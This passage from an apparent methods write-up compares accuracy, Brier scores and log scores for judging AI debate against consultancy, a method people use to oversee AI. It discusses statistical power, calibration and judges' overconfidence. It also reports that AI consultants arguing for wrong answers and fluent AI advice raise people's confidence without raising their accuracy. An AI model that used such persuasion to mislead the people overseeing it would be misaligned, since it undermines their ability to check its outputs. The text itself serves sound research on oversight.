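In that experiment, 60% of the verdicts in consultancy were right, but the Brier score of 0.335 was worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by reporting 50% every time. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time, but their average log score of −1.24 was worse than the −1 for a constant 50%.

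Both results are possible because a confident mistake lowers the score more than a confident correct answer raises it. The accuracy a judge needs to beat a constant 50% depends on the confidence they report. For the Brier score, it is halfway between 50% and the reported confidence. For the log score it is higher, and the difference grows as confidence approaches 100%.

| Confidence always reported | Accuracy needed for the Brier score | Accuracy needed for the log score |
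|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 65% | 66% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% |
| 95% | 72.5% | 78% |
| 99% | 74.5% | 85% |

A judge who is right 74% of the time and always reports 95% therefore beats one who always reports 50% on the Brier score but not on the log score. Real judges vary their confidence, so the table is only a rough guide to their averages.

Michael and colleagues attribute the low consultancy score to the penalty for extra rounds. They point out that the average judge would have scored higher by flipping a coin at the start than by going through a consultancy. But the penalty explains only part of the low score, because four rounds lower the score by at most 0.20, and adding that back only raises it to −1.04. Judges of human consultancies were also overconfident at most confidence levels, while judges of debates were overconfident only above 90% and underconfident below that.

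Despite these scores, the judges did learn something from consultancy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, they began near 50% and ended up right in about three cases out of four. Their overconfidence lowered the score, but a researcher with enough past data could correct for it and get a score better than −1.

In the COVID-19 experiment, even the score for debate, 0.231, was only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. Comparing the debate or consultancy score with 0.25 assumes that the ratings are probabilities, which low ratings in the same data contradict. The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy doesn't depend on that assumption.

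### Confidence that rises without accuracy

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people for five versions of their experimental procedure and kept 507 responses after exclusions. In the main comparison, 92 people each judged one debate and 80 each judged one consultancy, on topics such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 was the debater and the consultant. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges started with a correct belief about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist.

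| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |

After reading a debate, 19 judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way, a significant improvement (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests). After a consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 switched away from it, so the judges as a group were no more accurate than before. Their mean confidence still rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points after debate. Measured by confidence alone, consultancy would have looked more useful than debate.

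Showing that debate is better than consultancy requires comparing the two groups directly, even if accuracy improved significantly after debate and not after consultancy. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, and a standard test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.25. The researchers chose the sample size for a different comparison, and groups this small would often miss a real gap of nine points.

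Comparing the changes instead of the final results gives a different answer. Debate judges gained 16.3 points and consultancy judges lost 2.5, and a rough test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.03. However, the debate group began ten points lower. If that was partly bad luck, some of its members would have moved back towards 50% even without the debate. Analysing final accuracy while adjusting for each judge's first answer would deal with this problem better than either simple comparison.

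Confidence also grew when judges talked to one another. In another version of the experiment, small groups of people read a debate and then discussed it. Their mean confidence rose from 65.8 before the discussion to 71.1 after it, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When people discussed the debate with two language models instead, confidence rose from 71.1 to 76.1. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is well within the range of chance.

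Experiments on ordinary AI advice have found the same thing. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 812 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, chosen because the AI nearly always got them wrong. Some participants could consult the AI and others could not. With no money at stake, those without the AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and answered 28% of questions correctly, while those with it had an average confidence of 75.9 and answered 10% correctly. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones narrowed both gaps, but average confidence was still almost twice as high with the AI as without it.

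The advice was nearly always wrong, so we would expect accuracy to fall, and the experiment does not show that AI advice generally makes people less accurate. It does show that a fluent answer can make people much more confident even when it misleads them. A judge faces a similar situation when a consultant argues for the wrong answer. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people evaluated claims with AI advice written in several rhetorical styles. Every style raised their confidence, including those that did not improve their accuracy.

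Researchers therefore cannot tell from a rise in confidence whether a debate has helped unless they combine it with correctness, as the Brier and log scores do.

### Are confident judges right more often?

Judges can be overconfident on average and still be right more often when they are more confident. In that case, a supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and send the others for further checks. Researchers test this by discarding every judgment below a confidence threshold and calculating accuracy for the rest.

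Khan and colleagues recorded both accuracy and confidence for debates that judges read as finished transcripts. A threshold of 75% confidence kept 65% of the judgments, and 94% of those were right. Since overall accuracy was about 88%, about 77% of the discarded judgments must have been right, which makes them almost four times as likely to be wrong as the ones kept. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy at every threshold tried.

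Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern among less accurate judges. They pooled people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it, and used the confidence ratings from just after the debate. Accuracy was 61.3% for all judgments and 74.0% for those rated at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy by one percentage point, to 75.0%, and left 27.6% of the judgments. A supervisor who accepted only those judgments would be wrong on a quarter of them and would have to check nearly three-quarters of all cases some other way.

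In human debates, Michael and colleagues found that judgments made with at least 95% confidence were correct 88% of the time, only four points above the average for all debates. Some of the questions were faulty, which may explain part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. How well high confidence predicts accuracy therefore varies a great deal between experiments, and researchers need to check it for their own judges and debaters.

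Results at a threshold have an advantage over the Brier score when judges give ratings instead of probabilities. Stretching the scale so that a rating of 0 becomes 50% changes almost every Brier score, but the most confident 30% of judgments stay the same, and so does their accuracy. The method still assumes that a rating of 80 from one judge means roughly the same as a rating of 80 from another.

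Confidence can also help combine several verdicts on one question. Khan and colleagues tried several ways of pooling the judgments, and weighting each vote by the judge's confidence worked best. With six votes per question, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Most of that gain probably comes from having several judges, since a simple majority vote also improved accuracy.

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three after collecting their data. A simple majority vote was right in 62.5% of the groups, and a confidence-weighted vote in 65.3%. The difference is two groups, which is too small to show that the weighting helped.

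### Where the measures agree, and what remains untested

The table lists the debate result first in each pair, except for Parrish and colleagues, where it compares judges who read arguments with judges who did not.

| Study | Accuracy | Measure based on confidence | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, first payment scheme | 78% against 81%, without abstentions | Slider positions: no significant effect of arguments | Both measures tested, across both schemes |
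| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% against 74% | Log score −0.89 against −1.24; ECE 0.11 against 0.17 | Accuracy: p = 0.04 |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | 78% against 80% | Log score −1.20 against −1.16; ECE 0.16 against 0.17 | Accuracy: no significant difference |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% against 78% | Brier score lower after debate | Accuracy: p = 0.001 for transcripts, 0.048 with questions |
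| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% against 60.0% | Brier score 0.231 against 0.335 | Accuracy: p < 0.01 |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% against 48.8% | Mean confidence 67.9 against 73.4, not scored | Accuracy before and after debate: p = 0.028; between final results: about 0.25 by the calculation above |

Accuracy and the proper scores point in the same direction wherever a study reports both. The only disagreement is tiny and involves ECE, in the comparison of AI debate with AI consultancy. Mean confidence can point in the opposite direction from accuracy, as in the results from Carro and colleagues, but it is not a score, because it does not depend on whether the judge was right.

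The size of the difference is harder to compare. In the COVID-19 experiment, accuracy differed by ten points, but most of the large difference in Brier score came from how judges used their confidence. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a similar gap in accuracy accounted for most of the difference in log score. Two experiments with the same accuracy result can therefore differ in how far a supervisor could rely on the judges' stated confidence.

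The main results of the three experiments with a ten-point gap include p-values for the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy, but none for the Brier or log scores. Rahman and colleagues call their judges "significantly better calibrated" after debate, but give no p-value with the Brier scores. A difference that looks larger in these scores than in accuracy is not necessarily stronger evidence, because the scores can also vary more from trial to trial. For example, a few confident mistakes can change an average log score considerably.

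Testing these differences requires the individual scores, or at least their spread as well as the averages, and an analysis that allows for repeated judgments by the same person. Michael and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues have all made their data public, so other researchers could run the missing tests without recruiting new judges.

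## Which measure needs fewer trials to detect a real difference?

The Brier and log scores need about a third fewer trials than accuracy to detect a ten-point difference like those found so far, provided that judges report well-calibrated credences that vary with the strength of the evidence. They need no fewer trials if judges report the same confidence every time. Both results come from calculation, because nobody seems to have compared the measures directly on data from a debate experiment.

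### One verdict can decide significance

Michael and colleagues found a significant difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy (p = 0.04). Working back from their percentages gives about 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. With these reconstructed counts, small changes move the p-value across the conventional limit of 0.05:

| Change | p-value |
|---|---|
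| None | 0.043 |
| One more correct verdict in consultancy | 0.066 |
| One fewer correct verdict in debate | 0.059 |
| Same counts, with a standard correction for small samples | 0.063 |

When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences in skill between judges, they got a p-value of 0.0487, which is also close to the 0.05 threshold. A result with p = 0.043 is hardly stronger evidence than one with p = 0.066, but researchers and readers often treat the first as a finding and the second as a failure.

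If one consultancy judge had finished with 51% confidence in the correct answer instead of 49%, accuracy in consultancy would have risen by one percentage point, a tenth of the gap between the conditions. That judge's Brier score would have improved from 0.26 to 0.24, changing the average over 96 trials by only 0.0002. A single trial can change the average Brier score by 0.01, but only with a large change in the judge's confidence, such as from 1% to 99%.

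### From the size of a difference to the number of trials

The number of trials an experiment needs depends on how large the difference between conditions is compared with the variation between trials. Statisticians express this as the standardized difference, d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. For a study with two groups of equal size, a significance level of 5% and power of 80%,

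trials per group ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 15.7 in the formula is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold for 80% of experiments to find a significant result. Because the formula squares the standardized difference d, halving d quadruples the number of trials needed.

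For example, suppose judges are right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies in the long run, a difference of 0.10. Individual verdicts, scored 1 or 0, have a standard deviation of about 0.40, so d is 0.247 and the experiment needs about 255 trials per group.

The same calculation works for the Brier and log scores. If one measure needs 300 trials to detect a difference and another needs 200, the second has a relative efficiency of 300/200, or 1.5, compared with the first. Relative efficiency also equals the squared ratio of the second measure's d to the first's. A larger gap doesn't by itself make a measure more efficient. Multiplying every Brier score by 100 would make the gap 100 times larger, but it would also make the standard deviation 100 times larger, leaving d unchanged.

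To calculate d for the Brier and log scores, we need to know how judges' credences vary from trial to trial. Published averages don't show this, but we can estimate it with a simple model of a judge.

### A model of a calibrated judge

The model represents everything a judge learns in a trial as a single number, x. Positive values favour answer A and negative values favour answer B. If A is correct, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean d′/2 and standard deviation 1. If B is correct, the mean is −d′/2. d′ ("d prime") measures how strong the evidence tends to be in one condition, whereas d describes the difference between two conditions.

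The judge in the model is perfectly calibrated, so they convert the evidence into a credence using Bayes' rule. The two answers are equally likely at the start, so the odds on A are the height of the first bell curve at x divided by the height of the second. Taking the natural logarithm gives

log-odds on A = −(x − d′/2)²/2 + (x + d′/2)²/2 = d′x.

When A is correct, x has a mean of d′/2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the log-odds have a mean of d′²/2 and a standard deviation of d′. When B is correct, the log-odds on B have the same distribution. The judge favours the correct answer whenever its log-odds are above zero, and the probability of that is

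accuracy = Φ(d′/2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

One number, d′, therefore determines both the judge's accuracy and the full spread of their credences. This doesn't depend on how the model describes evidence. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013), a study of software that judges whether two recordings are of the same person, proves that if calibrated log-odds are normally distributed when one answer is correct, they are also normally distributed when the other is, with the same variance and the opposite mean. The variance must be twice the absolute value of the mean.

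Judges who are right 74% of the time have a d′ of 1.29. Their typical credence in the correct answer is 70%, and about two-thirds of their credences fall between 39% and 89%. Judges who are right 84% of the time have a d′ of 1.99 and a typical credence of 88%, with about two-thirds of their credences between 50% and 98%.

The model can fit real data well. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer used it to predict average log scores for 25 sets of recordings from the software's error rates alone. The predictions differed by about 2% from the best scores that recalibration could achieve. They also point out that calibrated scores do not have to be normally distributed. Human judges may not fit the model as well as the software did.

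### Trial counts in the model

With the distribution of credences known, numerical integration gives the average and standard deviation of each measure. For the comparison between 74% and 84%, the results are:

| Measure | 74% accurate | 84% accurate | Difference | Standard deviation | d | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.247 | 255 |
| Brier score | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.061 | 0.20 | 0.303 | 170 |
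| Log score | −0.75 | −0.52 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.306 | 170 |

The Brier score has a relative efficiency of 1.5 compared with accuracy. It would save about 85 trials per group, or 170 in total.

The Brier score needs fewer trials because it reduces the random variation from judges who finish close to 50%. In the model, when judges are 74% accurate overall, about a fifth of judgments end with a credence between 40% and 60% in the correct answer, and only 55% of those judgments are right. Accuracy scores each of them as 0 or 1, which adds almost as much random variation as a coin toss. Their Brier scores all lie between 0.16 and 0.36, so which side of 50% they happened to fall on matters much less.

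The saving is similar at other levels of accuracy in the low and middle range:

| Accuracy in the two conditions | Trials per group: accuracy | Brier score | Log score | Relative efficiency of the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 60% | 1,530 | 1,050 | 1,070 | 1.46 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 190 | 190 | 1.52 |
| 74% and 84% | 255 | 170 | 170 | 1.50 |

These illustrative counts describe imaginary judges who fit the model exactly. They also assume that trials are independent, which is not true when the same people judge many trials. The choice between the Brier and log scores makes little difference here, although it matters more when judges are overconfident or nearly always right. The size of the effect matters far more than the choice of measure. Detecting a five-point difference near chance takes about six times as many trials as detecting a ten-point difference in the middle of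 the range, whichever measure the researcher uses.

Under the model, scoring confidence would also increase the power of an experiment the size of Michael and colleagues' study. With 154 debates at a true accuracy of 84% and 96 consultancies at 74%, a test of accuracy has a power of about 48%, compared with about 65% for the Brier score and 67% for the log score. This improvement is useful but still leaves power below the usual target of 80%.

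### The cost of splitting a scale in two

When judges are not much better than chance (d′ is small) and debate raises d′ by a much smaller amount, Δ, relative efficiency approaches π/2, or about 1.57.

Accuracy is Φ(d′/2), which rises by Δ/(2√(2π)) near d′ = 0. The standard deviation of a verdict is 1/2 at 50% accuracy. Dividing the first by the second gives

d for accuracy = Δ/√(2π).

For the Brier score, let L be the log-odds on the correct answer. When L is small, the credence is approximately 1/2 + L/4, so the score is approximately 1/4 − L/4 + L²/16. Its average is 1/4 − d′²/16 and its standard deviation is d′/4. Raising d′ by Δ improves the average by d′Δ/8, and dividing by the standard deviation gives

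d for the Brier score = Δ/2.

The ratio of the squares is (1/4) ÷ (1/(2π)) = π/2.

The same number appears in older work on dichotomization, or splitting a continuous variable into two categories. Cohen (1983) showed in *The Cost of Dichotomization* that splitting one of two correlated, normally distributed variables at its mean leaves only 64% (2/π) of the variance it could explain. With a true correlation of 0.3, a study needs 84 cases for 80% power if it keeps the full scale and 133 if it splits one variable, an increase of 58%. Recording a verdict instead of a credence is a split of this kind. When accuracy is near chance, credences are roughly normal and centred close to 50%, so Cohen's result applies almost exactly.

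Splitting a scale away from its mean requires a larger sample than splitting it at the mean. Cohen calculated that a split one standard deviation from the mean raises the required sample by about 130%. That figure does not apply to accurate judges, because their Brier scores are far from normally distributed, with most close to 0 and a few very high.

Medical researchers often lose information by using yes-or-no outcomes. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) describes an analysis of 21,435 clinical trials by Erik, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. About two-thirds of the trials had a binary outcome, such as whether a patient improved. These trials had more participants on average than those with a numerical outcome, but also larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The trials studied different treatments and conditions, so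 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outcome measure, but it is what we would expect if researchers overestimate how much information a yes-or-no result contains.

Counting sometimes needs fewer trials than averaging. In a comment on Erik's post, a reader describes two groups with almost identical averages, one of which has twice the standard deviation of the other. A test of the averages would need about 39 million people per group to detect a difference, but counting how many people fall below a suitable cut-off would need only 443. The count detects the difference in spread, which a test of the averages doesn't measure. Whether that is an advantage depends on what the researcher wants to know.

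Another exception occurs when judges learn almost nothing from consultancy. The limit of π/2 assumes that debate adds only a little to the evidence judges already have. If calibrated judges learn nothing from consultancy, they always report 50%. If debate then raises accuracy to 55%, the experiment needs about 1,560 trials per group with accuracy and 1,940 with the Brier score. The average Brier score improves with the square of d′, so a little evidence hardly changes it. A calibrated judge who has learned very little stays close to 50% and scores close to 0.25.

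### Judges who always report the same confidence

The Brier and log scores can only save trials if judges are more confident in some trials than in others. Suppose that every judge, in both conditions, reports 80% for the answer they favour. A correct verdict has a Brier score of 0.04 and an incorrect one has 0.64. The average is therefore

Brier score = 0.64 − 0.60 × accuracy.

If judges always report 80% confidence in their answers, accuracies of 74% and 84% give average Brier scores of 0.196 and 0.136. The difference between these scores is 0.6 times the difference in accuracy, and the standard deviation is also 0.6 times as large, so the effect size d is still 0.247. The average log score (base 2) is −2.32 + 2 × accuracy, which gives the same d. All three measures therefore need 255 trials.

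The same holds for any constant confidence above 50%, even if it is badly calibrated. Both scores are then accuracy on a different scale. They also add little information beyond accuracy if judges nearly always choose between 75% and 85% and are no more accurate at 85%. Real judges probably fall somewhere between this case and the calibrated model. Scored confidence can also perform worse than in either case if judges' confidence varies for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

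### Why efficiency is not enough

If judges fitted the model, comparing their average confidence in the answer they favour would be far more efficient than using any of these measures. A calibrated judge's average confidence equals their accuracy, so it would be 74% in one condition and 84% in the other. Confidence varies much less from trial to trial than correctness does, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 instead of 0.40, so a researcher would need only about 30 trials per group. The researcher also wouldn't need to know the correct answers.

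This works only under the model's assumption that confidence is always justified. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, confidence rose more after consultancy, so a comparison of average confidence with enough trials would have very reliably detected a difference, but in favour of the wrong condition. Needing fewer trials is a reason to choose one measure over another only if both would favour the better condition.

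Language models are different because their probabilities can describe their own behaviour. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the usual method is to mark that answer right or wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends recording the probability the model assigned to the correct answer instead. This reduces the variance by two-thirds if the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The expected score stays the same because the probability is how often the model would answer correctly if asked repeatedly.

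A human judge who reports 80% credence in an answer is not saying that they would choose it on 80% of attempts. Averaging human judges' credences in the correct answer gives the linear score, which rewards judges for exaggerating their confidence. With a language model as the judge, researchers could use Miller's method to estimate its accuracy more precisely, but only if the model gives its verdict without first reasoning in writing.

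### Evidence from other fields

Forecasting researchers argue for the log score using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about choosing between two fully specified explanations of some data. At a given false positive rate, no test has more power than one based on the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two explanations. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their total log scores. So if two forecasters disagree and one of them is reporting the true probabilities, comparing their log scores should be close to the best possible test.

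Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, checked this in 10,000 simulated experiments. They drew outcomes from a normal distribution and compared a forecaster who knew that distribution with one who expected extreme outcomes more often. Tests using the log score came close to the theoretical maximum power, falling slightly short because a researcher has to estimate from the data how large a difference counts as significant.

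The argument applies only loosely to debate experiments. Lerch and colleagues note that it depends on one of the forecasters being exactly right, and neither group of judges is. The two groups also judge separate trials, so the researcher is comparing two averages rather than two explanations of the same outcomes. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) notes that the lemma also requires the test to have exactly the stated rate of false positives, which may not hold when the hypothesis is only that two forecasters perform equally well.

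The best score can also change from one setting to another. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) compares scores for forecasts of financial losses. In one simulation, changing only the scoring function raised a test's power from 0.304 to 0.624. Under different settings, the score that had reached 0.624 gave a power of only 0.393, while the others gave at least 0.874.

In psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, researchers estimate the weakest stimulus a person can reliably detect by asking for many two-way choices, typically 100 or more. *A quantitative confidence signal detection model* reports that adding probability judgments makes these estimates markedly more precise, or equally precise with fewer trials, in both simulations and human data. However, the method fits a model of how each person uses confidence instead of taking their reports at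 face value. It also uses many similar trials from one person, whereas debate judges usually see a different question each time.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the usual measures, such as accuracy, with one based on the log-probability a model gave to the correct answer, using 30 machine-learning benchmarks. They divided the spread of scores between different models by the variation within one model near the end of its training. Averaged over all the benchmarks, this ratio was 10.0 with the usual measures and 31.5 with the log-probability measure. Small models' scores also predicted the ranking of larger models better with the log-probability measure, putting 83.7% of pairs in the right order instead of 77.0%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, however, the share of correctly ordered pairs fell from 73.3% to 72.7%.

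Some of the reported gains from scoring probabilities look larger than they are. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten copies of a model that differed only in their random starting values, then divided each measure's average by its standard deviation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the ratio was 46 for accuracy and 382 for a measure based on probabilities. But a model that knew nothing would average about 25% on either measure, so much of the average does not reflect what the model knows. Subtracting 25% first gives ratios of 17 and 26. On HellaSwag, where models choose the right ending for a passage, the same correction puts accuracy ahead, at 391 to 226. The uncorrected ratios favour the probability measure on every benchmark the paper compared, partly because that measure varies little between models of any quality.

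These results support the idea that probabilities contain useful information beyond the verdict. They don't establish the relative efficiency of the two measures for human judges in debates, because that depends on how those judges use confidence.

### What the debate data could show

The individual judgments that Michael and colleagues published would give a more direct answer. Researchers could calculate d for accuracy, the Brier score and the log score from the same trials, or draw many smaller samples from the data and count how often each measure shows a significant difference. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) similarly measures how often a score detects a known flaw in weather-style forecasts with many variables. No one seems to have published this kind of analysis for debate.

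In the published averages, human debate and human consultancy differ by about 0.28 in log score, without the penalty for extra rounds. Accuracy has a d of 0.247, so the log score needs fewer trials only if its standard deviation is below 0.28/0.247, or about 1.1. The calibrated model predicts 0.76, which is well below that. But the judges in this experiment were overconfident when they reported high credences, and a judge who gives 95% to the wrong answer scores −4.3. If one judgment in ten scored −4.3 and the others all scored −0.5, the standard deviation would be 1.1, and the log score would no longer need fewer trials than accuracy.

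## When does reported confidence add noise instead of information?

Reported confidence adds noise when the numbers depend more on judges' habits than on the evidence. The estimate that scored confidence needs about a third fewer trials assumes that every judge converts evidence into probabilities correctly. Real judges round their answers, stay near 50% to be safe, or claim near-certainty too often. Rounding does little harm, but overconfidence near the top of the scale can make a log score much worse, and differences between judges can hide an effect that accuracy would detect.

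### How much error is too much?

Suppose a judge's report differs from their calibrated credence by a random error e that has nothing to do with the evidence. The Brier score is then

(1 − p − e)² = (1 − p)² − 2e(1 − p) + e².

The middle term averages out to zero, and the last term adds the same amount in both conditions. The difference between debate and consultancy therefore stays the same, but the scores vary more from trial to trial, so the experiment needs more trials. In the comparison between 74% and 84% accuracy, the experiment needed 170 trials per group with the Brier score and 255 with accuracy. Random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points raise the number for the Brier score to about 195, and a standard deviation of about 18 points removes its advantage over accuracy. This calculation ignores the ends of the scale and assumes that the errors don't change which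 answer the judge favours.

Rounding produces much smaller errors. When judges report confidence in multiples of 10%, the rounding errors have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so each group needs only two or three more trials. Khan and colleagues used a scale with 5-point steps, which makes the rounding errors even smaller. Their scale had no 50% option, but having to choose 55% raises an undecided judge's expected Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.2525.

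The Brier score keeps some of its advantage over accuracy even when judges answer only 0%, 50% or 100%. If the calibrated judges in the model rounded every credence to the nearest of these values, an experiment using the Brier score would need about 210 trials per group, still fewer than one using accuracy. The log score would be useless, because about 6% of the judgments would be both certain and wrong.

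Larger errors occur even in easy tasks. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) asked students how likely it was that a random draw had picked the red urn rather than the blue one, and showed them the right answer, such as eight in ten, on the screen. Among students who could see exactly how their payment depended on their report, 41.5% of reports were still wrong, and the wrong ones were off by 17 percentage points on average. That implies a root-mean-square error of at least 11 points across all reports. Random errors of that size would cancel about a third of the Brier score's saving.

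### A few confident mistakes

In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges were right 88% of the time when they reported at least 95% confidence. The table shows the average score of judges who are right 88% of the time and always report the same confidence.

| Reported confidence | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.106 | −0.53 |
| 95% | 0.111 | −0.58 |
| 99% | 0.118 | −0.81 |
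| 99.9% | 0.120 | −1.20 |
| 100% | 0.120 | −∞ |

The Brier score hardly changes between 95% and 100% confidence, because the penalty for a single mistake is at most 1. Under the log score, the penalty for a mistake is 4.32 bits at 95%, 6.64 at 99% and 9.97 at 99.9%. Judges who report 99.9% therefore get a worse log score than someone who always answers 50%, even though the judges are right 88% of the time.

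A single confidence report can noticeably change an experiment's result. If the judge in one of the 96 human consultancies had been wrong with 99% confidence instead of 95%, the average log score would have fallen by 0.024, almost 9% of the gap between human debate and human consultancy. The average Brier score would have changed by 0.0008, about 1% of the gap that the calibrated model predicts.

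Some confident mistakes have nothing to do with the debate. The debaters in the same study, who had read the stories, rated the official answer as wrong in 3% of cases and as completely arguable in another 10%. A judge who rejects a bad argument can still lose 6.64 bits if the answer key is wrong. Khan and colleagues read the explanations for all 161 wrong judgments in their main test and found a few, probably about five, in which the judge had selected the wrong answer by accident.

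Slips and faulty answer keys affect accuracy too, but less than they affect the Brier and log scores. Using the spread in the calibrated model, changing a 99% report from right to wrong moves a trial's accuracy by 2.5 standard deviations, its Brier score by 4.9, and its log score by 8.7.

Language model judges can make this problem worse. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts that their human judges had read and found it consistently overconfident, while the humans were underconfident. The model sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the positions of the two answers. In apparently a quarter of these cases, it was still more than 98% confident. At least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, and a log score penalizes a wrong verdict at that confidence by more than 5.6 bits.

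### What a cap gains and hides

The 95% cap in Khan and colleagues' study applied while judges were choosing their answers. Researchers can also clip reports afterwards, for example by treating anything above 95% as 95%. The resulting score depends heavily on the limit. If judges report 100% and are right 88% of the time, the same data give an average log score of −1.20 when clipped at 99.9%, −0.81 at 99% and −0.58 at 95%. Researchers should therefore fix the limit before they see any results.

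If reported confidence is capped at 95%, a judge who is 98% sure still has no reason to lie, because reporting 95% gives the best expected score available. But the researcher can no longer distinguish a judge who is 95% sure from one who is 99.9% sure. Suppose judges feel 99.9% sure and are right 95% of the time. Under the cap they look perfectly calibrated, although they are wrong 50 times as often as they believe. That overconfidence would matter to a supervisor who planned to skip further checks whenever a judge felt certain.

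The Brier score limits the penalty for any single mistake, so researchers who use it don't have to cap the probabilities that judges report. They can let judges report anything from 0% to 100% and see which ones claim certainty.

### Judges who use the scale differently

In an invented experiment, eight equally skilled judges are right in 70% of debates and 60% of consultancies. Four are cautious and always report 55% for the answer they favour, while the other four are bold and always report 95%. Their expected Brier scores are:

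| | Consultancy | Debate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious judge | 0.2425 | 0.2325 | 0.01 |
| Bold judge | 0.3625 | 0.2725 | 0.09 |

The researcher randomly assigns four judges to debate and four to consultancy, and each completes 100 trials. The apparent benefit of debate then depends on where the bold judges end up:

| Bold judges in debate / consultancy | Brier score, debate | Brier score, consultancy | Apparent improvement | Chance of this split |
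|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 1 | 0.2625 | 0.2725 | 0.01 | 23% |
| 2 / 2 | 0.2525 | 0.3025 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 1 / 3 | 0.2425 | 0.3325 | 0.09 | 23% |

In the remaining 3% of cases, all the bold judges land in one group. If that group is debate, debate has a worse Brier score than consultancy. Accuracy is 70% for debate and 60% for consultancy under every split, and with 400 trials per condition, an ordinary test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.003. Even with an equal split, a test comparing the judges' average Brier scores gives a p-value of about 0.2, because the scores within each group differ so much.

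Researchers can remove the effect of chance differences between the judges in each condition by giving every judge 50 debates and 50 consultancies, then comparing each judge's two scores. After allowing for random variation in the verdicts, the average improvement in Brier score is 1.9 standard errors with this design and 1.3 when different judges handle each condition. Statistical significance requires about two. The improvement in accuracy is 3.0 standard errors with either design. The Brier result is still weaker because debate raises every judge's accuracy by ten points but improves a cautious judge's Brier score only a ninth as much as a bold judge's.

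Real judges differ in skill as well as in style. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges judged 36 human debates between them and were right in every one. Differences in skill affect accuracy as well as scored confidence, so comparing each judge with themselves helps with either measure.

Khan and colleagues followed this design, giving each judge about the same number of trials in every condition and varying which questions each judge saw in which condition. They found that average Brier scores varied more from judge to judge in consultancy than in debate, mainly because of consultancies that argued for the wrong answer. Some of that spread must reflect how easily each judge was misled, not only how they used the scale.

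Michael and colleagues had less control over which people judged which condition. They introduced consultancy in June, four months into data collection, and the group of participants changed over that time. Their check for differences between judges covers accuracy but not the log score, so some of the gap in log score could come from different people judging the two conditions.

### Correcting the scale

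Recalibration replaces each confidence level that judges report with the accuracy they usually achieve at that level. The researcher fits the correction on one set of trials, then applies it to another set to compare debate with consultancy.

In the invented experiment, a correction fitted to each judge's earlier trials in both conditions would replace both 55% and 95% with 65%, the judge's overall accuracy. Every judge's Brier score would then improve from 0.2425 with consultancy to 0.2125 with debate, and a test of these scores would be exactly as powerful as a test of accuracy. Recalibration can't make the test more powerful than that, because these judges never vary their confidence. If they were more confident when the evidence was stronger, a test of the corrected scores could be more powerful than a test of accuracy.

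A simple correction multiplies every judge's log-odds by one number. Multiplying by about 0.68 turns 95% into 88%, but it also turns 80% into 72%. Lowering the 80% would be a mistake for the debate judges in the study by Michael and colleagues, who were overconfident above 90% but underconfident below it. Their confidence needs a more flexible correction, which takes more data to fit. A correction fitted to one experiment may also fail in another. The debate judges in Khan and colleagues' study answered the same kind of question but were underconfident overall.

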